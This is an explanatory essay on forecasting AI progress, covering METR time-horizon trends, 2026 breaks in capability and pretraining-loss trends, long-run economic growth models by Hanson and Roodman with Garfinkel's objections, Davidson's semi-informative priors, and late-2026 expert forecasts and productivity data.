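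By February the next model had reached about 12 hours. Cotra gave up the forecast ten months early in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* and guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, which would take more than four doublings instead of two. The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks left that were hard enough. The doubling time is better established than the number of hours. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in several ways in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10%, while one kind of error in the human times could change the hours by a factor of 2.3.

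### Two breaks in 2026

Epoch AI also publishes a capabilities index that combines many tests into one score. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174, five points above the previous record. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that this was higher than even the steeper trend for reasoning models would have predicted, but caution that it is "just one data point". About a week later Epoch AI found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored roughly the same, which makes it less likely that Fable's high score was due to luck in measurement.

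The apparent new trend in the index may partly reflect a change in which company's models it follows. In a late 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that no company's progress has sped up twice. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did so in late 2025. The index records the best model from any company, so it reflected OpenAI's progress first and Anthropic's later. If both speed-ups came from the same kind of training, which Anthropic adopted later, the second repeats the first at a different company and gives no reason to expect a third.

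The second break was in pretraining loss. In the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text. Its loss is its average surprise, the same measure that researchers used to test vintage models. In November OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year since February, 7.1 times as fast.

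The exact ratio is uncertain. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives a range of four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a worry that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. The sample of code is small, and OpenAI changed how it divides text into pieces when it moved from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. But that change came in 2024 and can't easily explain a sharp fall two years later.

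Loss and the capabilities index would have misled a forecaster at different times. Loss hardly moved between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 in late 2025, which would have suggested to anyone following it alone that progress had stalled. Yet models improved greatly, mostly through the second stage of training, in which they are trained on problems and rewarded for good answers. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that GPT-4o and OpenAI's later model o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. In early 2026, loss began to fall quickly, but the capabilities index showed no break at the same time.

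Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, considers loss an excellent tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after the first stage of training, but loss leaves out the second stage altogether. A trend can therefore be a sound basis for forecasting one thing and a bad one for forecasting something that sounds almost the same.

### When trends hold and what warns of a break

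Albright explained the long trends in computing by arguing that each improvement helped cause the next. Cheaper chips had more uses, which brought in more people and money and led to further improvements. Many companies contributed, so one firm's failure had little effect on the trend. By contrast, supersonic airliners had a few customers and two main development programmes, and each gain in speed required more fuel.

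A trend is less likely to continue when it depends on something that cannot keep growing. If spending on a technology starts at $1 billion a year and triples every year, it will reach $59 trillion in ten years, around half of what the whole world produces. Growth must slow before then, though the arithmetic doesn't show when. Trends in test scores have a similar limit, because scores level off once AI models have nearly mastered a test, whether or not the models keep improving. Sarma and colleagues report that leading AI tests often reach this point within two years.

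New methods can push progress above its past trend. Reasoning models did so in 2024, and AI systems that speed up AI research may be doing so now. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, and attributes most of the speed-up to AI. Outsiders can't fully check the estimate, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that AI accounts for less than half of the speed-up after counting the extra computing power that Anthropic gave its researchers. The cause matters for extrapolation because computing power has to be bought each year, whereas better AI could keep making research faster.

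The break in OpenAI's loss trend may have a more ordinary cause. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests that OpenAI failed for two years to scale up the first stage of training, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, loss fell slowly before 2026 because of a temporary obstacle and has fallen quickly since then because OpenAI was catching up, so neither trend would be a good guide to 2027. Outsiders knew about the obstacle at the time, so a forecaster in 2025 could have predicted that loss would fall faster once OpenAI overcame it, but not that this would happen in February.

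## Using the long record of growth to forecast transformative AI

Detailed records of AI progress cover only a short period, so some forecasters use estimates of how the world economy has grown since before farming began. From the same estimates, some expect output to keep growing by 2% or 3% a year, while others expect growth to explode within decades. The early figures are too uncertain, and the sharp accelerations too few, to show who is right. Forecasts made in 2026 are just as far apart, and productivity figures so far show no clear break from the earlier trend.

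### One record, two readings

In *Hyperbolic growth*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano lists how long each doubling of world output has taken since the year 0, using estimates compiled by the economist Brad DeLong.

| Year the doubling ended | Years it took |
|---|---|
| 1000 | 1,000 |
| 1570 | 600 |
| 1765 | 200 |
| 1860 | 100 |
| 1900 | 40 |
| 1940 | 40 |
| 1960 | 20 |
| 1975 | 15 |
| 1995 | 20 |

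The table shows growth speeding up for most of two thousand years, but holding steady over the last three rows. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) reports that output doubled again between 2000 and 2019, so the steady period has continued.

How much weight that period should get depends on whether history is measured in years or doublings. The years from 1960 to 2019 are only 3% of the time since the year 0, but they contain three of the ten doublings. A forecaster who counts doublings will therefore take the recent steadiness more seriously than one who counts years, who will treat it as a brief pause.

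### A forecast that reached its date

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to nearly 2,000 years of population estimates. The curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. The exact day was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday. The calculation had a margin of error of five and a half years either way. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, reports that the curve was fairly accurate until about 1993. For 2016 it predicted about 17 billion people, more than twice the actual population.

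The curve failed because people chose to have fewer children. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half. A commenter on *Modeling the Human Trajectory* thinks this is unsurprising, because models of early growth naturally stop working at some point.

The historian Henry Adams made a similar forecast before von Foerster. He noticed that coal output kept doubling, and in 1909 he predicted that technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Both dates have passed. Yet von Foerster's curve gave good forecasts for three decades, longer than most forecasts last, and nothing in the population figures of 1960 showed when it would fail.

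### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson divides the last two million years into three modes of growth, each with its own constant rate. In his 2000 revision, output doubled every 224,000 years in the hunting mode, every 909 years in the farming mode and every 6.3 years in the industrial mode. Economists estimate early output mainly from population, because most people lived close to subsistence until about 1800.

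The projection takes three steps:

1. Farming made growth 224,000/909, or about 246, times faster.
2. Industry made it 909/6.3, or about 144, times faster.
3. If the next mode brings a speed-up of the same size, output will double every 6.3/246 years, which is about 9 days, or every 6.3/144 years, which is about 16 days.

At 16 days per doubling, the economy would double about 23 times in a year and grow several million-fold. Hanson admits this sounds fantastic, but points out that similar predictions made before farming or industry would have sounded just as fantastic.

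The projection is based on two transitions. If each speed-up is an independent draw from the same distribution, the next one is equally likely to be the largest, the middle or the smallest of the three, so it has a two in three chance of falling outside the range of the first two, 144 to 246. This calculation assumes that there will be another speed-up. Hanson adds the earlier growth of animal brains as a third case, which gives an estimate of about 15 days, but brain size is not a measure of economic output.

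The industrial figure is also doubtful. The world economy has never doubled in 6.3 years, which would take growth of almost 12% a year. Hanson explained this by arguing that the world was halfway through a slow transition, and that the industrial mode would overtake the farming mode around 2020. Growth has not risen towards 12% since then. If we start instead from the 19 years that output took to double up to 2019, the same two speed-ups give a next doubling time of four to seven weeks.

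Hanson also fitted a simpler model with four modes instead of three. It matched the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% instead of 1.7%, but its forecasts of the next doubling time ranged from 18 days to four years. The forecast therefore depends heavily on a choice between models that fit the data about equally well.

Hanson tested both models using only data up to 1900. World output grew 37-fold over the next century. The four-mode model predicted 35-fold growth, and the three-mode model, which Hanson prefers, predicted 22-fold. The three-mode model placed the takeover by industry around 2060 instead of 2020, and Hanson concludes that the dates are less reliable than the growth rates. His dates for the next transition vary widely. If the industrial mode multiplied output only as much as the farming or hunting mode did, it would have ended in 1976 or 1996. Other ways of counting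 give dates between 2067 and 2120.

### Roodman's accelerating growth

David Roodman, then a researcher at the funder now called Coefficient Giving, treats the same history as one continuous acceleration. In a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, a 2020 post by the Oxford researcher Ben Garfinkel, he gives the core of the model as:

g = s × y^B

Here *g* is the growth rate, *y* is output, and *s* and *B* are constants estimated from the data. If *B* is 0, growth is exponential and the doubling time never changes. If *B* is greater than 0, a larger economy grows faster. Roodman estimates that *B* is about 0.55 for output since 10,000 BC.

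If *B* is above 0, output reaches infinity in finite time, because each doubling is shorter than the last by a fixed proportion. With *B* at 0.55, each doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.55, or about 1.46, so the next doubling takes only 68% as long. The last doubling took 19 years, from 2000 to 2019, and the next would take 13 years, then 9, then 6, and so on. This infinite series sums to 13/(1 − 0.68), or about 41 years, so output would become infinite by about 2060.

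Roodman's full model adds random shocks, such as plagues and wars, and is fitted to the whole series. Its median date for infinite output is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. This is earlier than 2060 because, at today's level of output, the model predicts faster growth than the world has had.

The acceleration also has a basis in ordinary economics. Suppose an economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, people invest enough to double all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and better technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. The next generation has four times as much to invest, so each input grows by 4 units instead of 1, from 2 to 6. Output reaches 6 × 6, or 36, which is a ninefold increase, compared with fourfold in the first generation.

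The economist Robert Solow's standard growth model avoids this result by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate whatever the size of the economy. That assumption gives steady growth, but it doesn't explain why richer societies do more research.

Roodman also used the model to simulate alternative histories from 10,000 BC. In one of 20 runs, growth exploded before 3000 BC, while in others it had not exploded by AD 5000. In the model, the date of an explosion therefore depends heavily on chance, but an eventual explosion is almost certain, with odds of 10⁶⁹ to 1 from 2019 onwards. Those odds assume that the equation is right, and the chance that it is wrong is far greater than one in 10⁶⁹.

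The fit gives some reason to doubt the equation. When Roodman fitted the model to data up to 1700, output in 1820 was higher than in 95% of the simulated paths. Growth up to 1870 and 1913 was also surprisingly fast, and growth since 1990 has been surprisingly slow. The Industrial Revolution therefore looks more like a break with the past than the model allows.

Roodman treats the model's prediction of infinite output as a sign that some factor it leaves out will become important, rather than as a literal forecast. When he added natural resources that growth can use up, the simulated economy exploded and then collapsed. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2026) still gives a median explosion year of 2047, but contrasts it with a reasonable view based on present conditions, in which growth settles at 2.5% a year or less. His main conclusion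 is that the world economy may be less stable than two centuries of growth suggest.

### Garfinkel's objections and the replies

A good fit means little if the data are guesses. Garfinkel traced the population figures that the economist Michael Kremer used in a classic 1993 paper on accelerating growth. As far as he could tell, the figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC came from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Scholars who fill gaps in such records may also rely on their own ideas about how populations grow, so a curve fitted to the results may partly reflect those ideas.

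Garfinkel found almost no evidence that growth was accelerating steadily before the Industrial Revolution. He thinks a one-off transition from slow to fast growth explains the record at least as well. When he fitted an equation like Roodman's to Kremer's population figures up to 1700, the exponent came out between about −0.2 and 0.5. That range includes zero, which would mean plain exponential growth, and nearly reaches Roodman's 0.55 for output, so the early figures are consistent with both views.

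Christiano replied that growth must have sped up at some time before 1700. If population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, and had grown at the same rate for the previous 10,000 years, it would have grown about 13,000-fold by AD 1. If about 200 million people were alive in AD 1, the starting population would have been only about 15,000, far below the usual estimate of several million. But Christiano accepts that the argument depends on the figure for AD 1. If population only doubled between AD 1 and 1500, the same method gives 100-fold growth in the earlier period and a starting population of two million, which is plausible.

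Christiano also argued that a model with three separate growth rates has more adjustable numbers than a single accelerating curve, so it should fit better even if it is wrong. Yet it fits the more reliable data since 1500 badly. Garfinkel answered that a transition lasting several centuries would not produce a neat curve. Crops from the Americas, such as potatoes and maize, also raised population after 1500, which was a historical accident.

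Roodman argued that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether growth rises in exact proportion to the size of the economy (a *B* of 1), although any *B* above 0 produces an explosion. He also conceded that growth may have come in bursts, and that all of them may be over.

Even if Garfinkel is right about the past, explosive growth remains possible. In *A note on historical economic growth*, Karnofsky asks whether a history of separate growth modes could lead to another, faster one. Garfinkel's criticism removes a reason to expect acceleration on a particular date without giving a reason to expect steady growth for ever.

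### Why steady growth could speed up again

Growth theory can explain both the long acceleration and the century of steady growth that followed, as Tom Davidson, a colleague of Roodman's, explains in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*. In the most plausible models, new ideas become harder to find, so steady growth requires an exponentially growing number of people to look for them. For most of history, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, and growth sped up. In the last century or so, richer families began to have fewer children, which broke this feedback loop.

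AI could restore the link between a richer economy and more researchers. If computers can do research, a richer economy can build more researchers even if people don't have more children. This is the main reason for connecting the growth record with transformative AI, and a better one than the shape of any curve. The forecast therefore depends on how much of the work of research AI can do, because any parts that still need people will hold back the rest.

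Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) also argues that it would be strange to rule out another increase in growth just because the last 120 years have been steady. Nobody knows exactly why growth sped up over the long run or why it has been roughly constant since 1900. Davidson considers both explosive growth, defined as more than 30% a year, and stagnation plausible in this century.

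### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson also asked what someone could forecast about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do intellectual work as well as people can, if they knew only how long people had been trying to build it and how much effort had gone into it. *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021) identifies severe problems with using Laplace's rule of succession, the obvious tool for this forecast. The rule implies that when AI research began as a field in 1956, there was a one-half chance of building AGI in the first year.

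Starting with a 50% chance of success in the first year distorts later estimates. Suppose that in 1956 someone gave a 20% chance that AGI was impossible and otherwise followed Laplace's rule. By 2020 they should have been 94% sure that it was impossible, only because 64 years had passed without it. If they had started with a 1% chance of success in the first year, they should have been only 29% sure.

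Davidson therefore uses a family of rules with four inputs: a starting date, a definition of one trial, the probability of success on the first trial, and a number that sets how quickly failures lower the estimate. In the simplest case, if the probability on the first trial is *p* and there have been *n* failures, the chance of at least one success in the next *m* trials is:

m / (1/p − 1 + n + m)

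With one trial a year from 1956 to 2020, *n* is 64, and *m* is 16 for the years up to 2036. To choose *p*, the forecaster needs a reference class. The table gives some illustrative choices.

| Basis for the first-trial probability | First year | By 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule | 1/2 | 20% |
| Ambitious research goals, if one in 100 succeeds each year | 1/100 | 9% |
| Famous mathematical conjectures, if one in 300 falls each year | 1/300 | 4% |
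| Changes as large as farming or industry, two in about 10,000 years | 1/5,000 | 0.3% |

The answers differ by a factor of more than 60, although everyone in the example has seen the same 64 years of failure. This is the reference-class problem again. As with the years without nuclear war, the record of failure does little to resolve it.

The definition of a trial matters too. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains that Davidson used three definitions, based on calendar years, researchers' work and computing power. If spending on computing doubles every year, each year's spending exceeds that of all earlier years combined, so a single decade can contain nearly all the effort ever made. When trials are defined by computing power, it therefore hardly matters whether the attempt began in 1956 or at the dawn of civilisation.

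Davidson's central estimate was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%. A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* called the method useless, arguing that nobody can say what a "first trial" at building AGI was or why its probability should bear on later ones. Another replied that the estimate comes mostly from the reference classes. This answers the objection, but it also means that the forecast can be no better than those reference classes. The method is most useful for showing that past failure does not justify a probability near zero.

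### Karnofsky on the burden of proof

Many people think a forecast of transformative AI is so extraordinary that it needs extraordinary evidence. In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Karnofsky treats this reaction as a claim about starting probabilities. A startup founder who expects to build the next Google has a heavy burden of proof because nearly all startups fail. The burden for transformative AI likewise depends on how low its starting probability should be.

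Karnofsky put the chance that this is the most important century in history at between 15% and 30%. Humans have existed for 500 to 50,000 centuries, depending on how we define them. If the future is as long as the past, the chance that a randomly chosen century is the most important one is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. Karnofsky replies that this century is not random. The economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier ones combined, and it could not keep growing at the current rate for another 80 centuries or so. He estimates that these considerations raise the starting probability only to about 1 in 1,000.

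Moving from 1 in 1,000 to 20% requires evidence about 250 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The narrower claim that someone will build transformative AI by 2060 requires much weaker evidence. Davidson's starting estimate for AGI by then was 13%, while Karnofsky gave about 50% to an AI that could automate research. Evidence only seven times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false would be enough to move from 13% to 50%.

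The conclusion depends on the starting point, so most of the argument lies in choosing it. Karnofsky relied on reports by Davidson and Roodman, and disclosed that Open Philanthropy, which he then helped to lead, had produced them. He also rejected the complaint that researchers have always promised human-level AI soon. A review of old forecasts found that excessive optimism was concentrated between 1956 and 1973, and that few experts afterwards expected such AI in the medium term. Karnofsky's case is a good answer to anyone who dismisses the forecast without looking at evidence, but it does less to support a probability of 50% over, say, 25%.

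### Extrapolation or first principles

Davidson's method deliberately ignores how AI works, but Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, thinks forecasters should start with how AI works. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) contrasts extrapolating from the record of what AI can already do with estimating how hard a task is in principle, given what the human brain needs to do it.

Forecasts extrapolated from past automation have missed changes in the kinds of tasks machines can do. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne tied automation to tasks that a programmer could specify with explicit rules, but neural networks later learned tasks that nobody could specify that way. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could do, and it did not include programming, mathematics or answering questions, all of which AI systems have since learned to do.

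Erdil finds the same weakness in an influential estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu. Acemoglu assumed that about 20% of the work in the American economy is exposed to language models, and that automating 23% of that, or 4.6% of all work, would be profitable. Saving about 15% on those tasks gives a total gain of roughly 0.7% over ten years. Erdil considers this reasonable for a better version of existing chatbots, but expects AI to learn many tasks that the calculation leaves out.

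Erdil's alternative starts with the brain, which performs perhaps 10¹⁵ operations a second. A person lives about a billion seconds by the age of 30, so learning an adult's skills takes at most about 10²⁴ operations. Developers had passed that level by 2023, which suggests that they lack the right method rather than the computing power. Erdil assumes that finding the method could take anywhere from about 10³⁰ operations, an upper estimate of what people have already used, to 10⁴⁵, an upper limit on what evolution could have used. That range spans 15 tenfold steps, and a thousandfold increase in computing by 2030 would cover three of them. If each step is equally likely to be enough, the chance of finding the method by then is 20%. Erdil halves this to 10% to allow for mistakes in the model, then argues that the true figure should be higher because engineers can make up for a worse method with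 more computing.

The calculation shows that expecting human-level AI soon is not absurd, but the probability comes mostly from giving each step an equal chance. Someone who expected most of the difficulty near the top of the range would get a much lower probability from the same facts about the brain. Erdil's examples include only extrapolators who failed, and he does not count how often reasoning from first principles has failed. He allows that extrapolation works better for tasks that AI can already do a little, which fits the mixed record of trends in AI tests. The first-principles method is most useful for tasks with no trend to extend, where it is also hardest to check.

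### Transformationalists, skeptics and normal technology

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that such disputes are more about history than about computers. They call people who expect AGI to remake society "transformationalists" and those who doubt it "skeptics". Strong transformationalists think the change is inevitable, and weak ones think it is probable. Weak skeptics also make long-range forecasts but expect slower progress, while strong skeptics doubt that anyone can make useful ones.

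The two camps disagree about whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can forecast, and whether technology will keep accelerating. On the last point, Fisher and Severini compare the growth of new ideas with the growth of bottlenecks, the problems that hold progress back. Progress accelerates if ideas grow faster and stagnates if bottlenecks do. They cite an estimate that research productivity halves about every 13 years, so research effort must double in that time to keep progress steady.

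The choice of curve has misled skeptics as well. Theodore Modis, a critic of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, holds that growth under competition follows an S-curve, which rises quickly and then levels off. In 2005 he fitted one to internet use and expected it to settle at about 72% of the population, but in the United States it has passed 90%. The data available in 2005 were not enough to determine where use would level off.

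Fisher and Severini conclude that transformationalists have the heavier burden, because they must be right on all three questions. If each answer independently has an 80% chance of being right, there is a 51% chance that all three are right. This is a serious problem for anyone who calls transformation inevitable, but not for someone who thinks it about as likely as not. A skeptic who is sure that transformation won't happen must be just as sure that at least one of the answers is wrong.

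The best-known recent case for continuity is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products and adopting them, and argue that the speed at which people, organisations and laws can change limits adoption. They expect the main economic effects to take decades. One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

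This argument explains why AI can do impressively well on tests and still have little effect on the economy. It is weaker where only a few people have to agree to adopt AI, as when an AI company uses its own models for research.

Some transformationalists answer all such comparisons by saying that AI differs in kind from every earlier technology. Electricity could not invent anything, they argue, so its slow spread is no guide to a machine that can. Critics object that this claim can be used to dismiss any precedent. Its defenders can say that base rates do not apply because no earlier invention was intelligent, that bottlenecks do not matter because a sufficiently intelligent system would get round them, and that present systems are not evidence against the claim because it is about future ones. The critics add that historians still disagree about how much the internet added to output, even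 with full records, so predicting the effects of an unprecedented system by argument alone should be harder still.

The objection is strong against appeals to unlimited intelligence, but a precedent is useful only if it shares the relevant causes. Television and telephones had no means of automating thought, so their failure to automate it is little evidence about AI. The claim that AI is different deserves weight when it includes a specific difference and a consequence that people can check. For instance, companies can copy a trained AI worker in minutes, while a human worker takes decades to raise and educate. If this difference matters as much as Davidson's argument implies, research output should rise with computing power even where the number of scientists stays the same.

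### Forecasts and productivity in late 2026

Forecasts differ as much as the theories do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports forecasts of when AI will outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. Roodman's date is also 2047, but this is a coincidence because his forecast concerns the size of the economy rather than what AI can do. The panel answered in April and May, before OpenAI published the figures showing this year's rapid fall in pretraining loss.

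Laboratory leaders expect AGI much sooner. In October 2026 The Free Press Journal reported that Demis Hassabis expected it within two to three years, by which he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. According to Digg, Shane Legg, another co-founder of DeepMind, gave a provisional 65% chance in November that "Minimal AGI", a lower standard, would arrive before 2028. These people have seen models that outsiders have not. They also work for companies that gain from high expectations, and have spent their careers among people who share them. Anthropic's survey *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026) found that 91% of its staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults.

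Part of the gap comes from the wording. The institute's question requires success in every occupation, while a system could have every human cognitive ability, on average, and still fall short of the best professionals in some of them. But differences in definition can't easily account for a gap of two decades.

The productivity figures fit continuity so far. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in American businesses outside farming grew 2.1% in the year to the third quarter, a growth rate near the bottom of its range over the previous two years. The whole economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% that quarter, but Axios attributed the upward revision of that figure partly to investment in AI, and building data centres adds to output whether or not the AI inside them makes anyone more productive.

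This is evidence against a growth explosion already being under way, but weak evidence about the next decade. Suppose fully automated businesses make up 0.1% of the economy and double in size every year. They add only 0.1 percentage points to growth at first, too little to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations. Within seven years they would make up more than a tenth of the economy and add over ten points a year. Such a change would show up late in aggregate figures, so a forecaster should look for small sectors that already grow at that pace and ask what would stop them.

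### What the two revolutions would look like in other histories

Of Hanson's two transitions, farming is better evidence of what usually happens than industrialisation. People in the Near East, China, New Guinea, Mexico and the Andes took up farming independently. These cases are close to separate runs of the same experiment, and they suggest farming would have appeared in most histories that resembled ours. Industrialisation began only once, in Britain.

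How likely an industrial revolution was elsewhere depends on why it happened in Britain. Garfinkel summarises an explanation by the economic historian Robert Allen, in which expanding trade raised British wages while coal stayed unusually cheap, giving employers a reason to build machines that replaced workers and burned coal. If industry needed both high wages and cheap coal, growth in many other possible histories might have stayed at the farming rate for centuries longer. If growing trade and knowledge would soon have produced machines somewhere else, the Industrial Revolution was much less of an accident.

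This uncertainty weakens confident forecasts of steady growth. Growth of 2% or 3% a year may be one stretch of a path that could have sped up or stalled, and a forecaster in 1700 who extrapolated from the previous centuries would have missed the largest change in economic history. The same uncertainty undermines the claim that acceleration is inevitable, because without cheap coal in Britain, Hanson would have had a different second speed-up to project from, or none, and Roodman's equation would have given another date.

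Expectations may also affect the outcome. Fisher and Severini argue that if AGI becomes inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was and raced to build it first. A government convinced that a rival will build AGI whatever happens has little reason to propose a joint slowdown. If both sides think this way, AGI will arrive as predicted, and its arrival will not show whether a slowdown could have worked.
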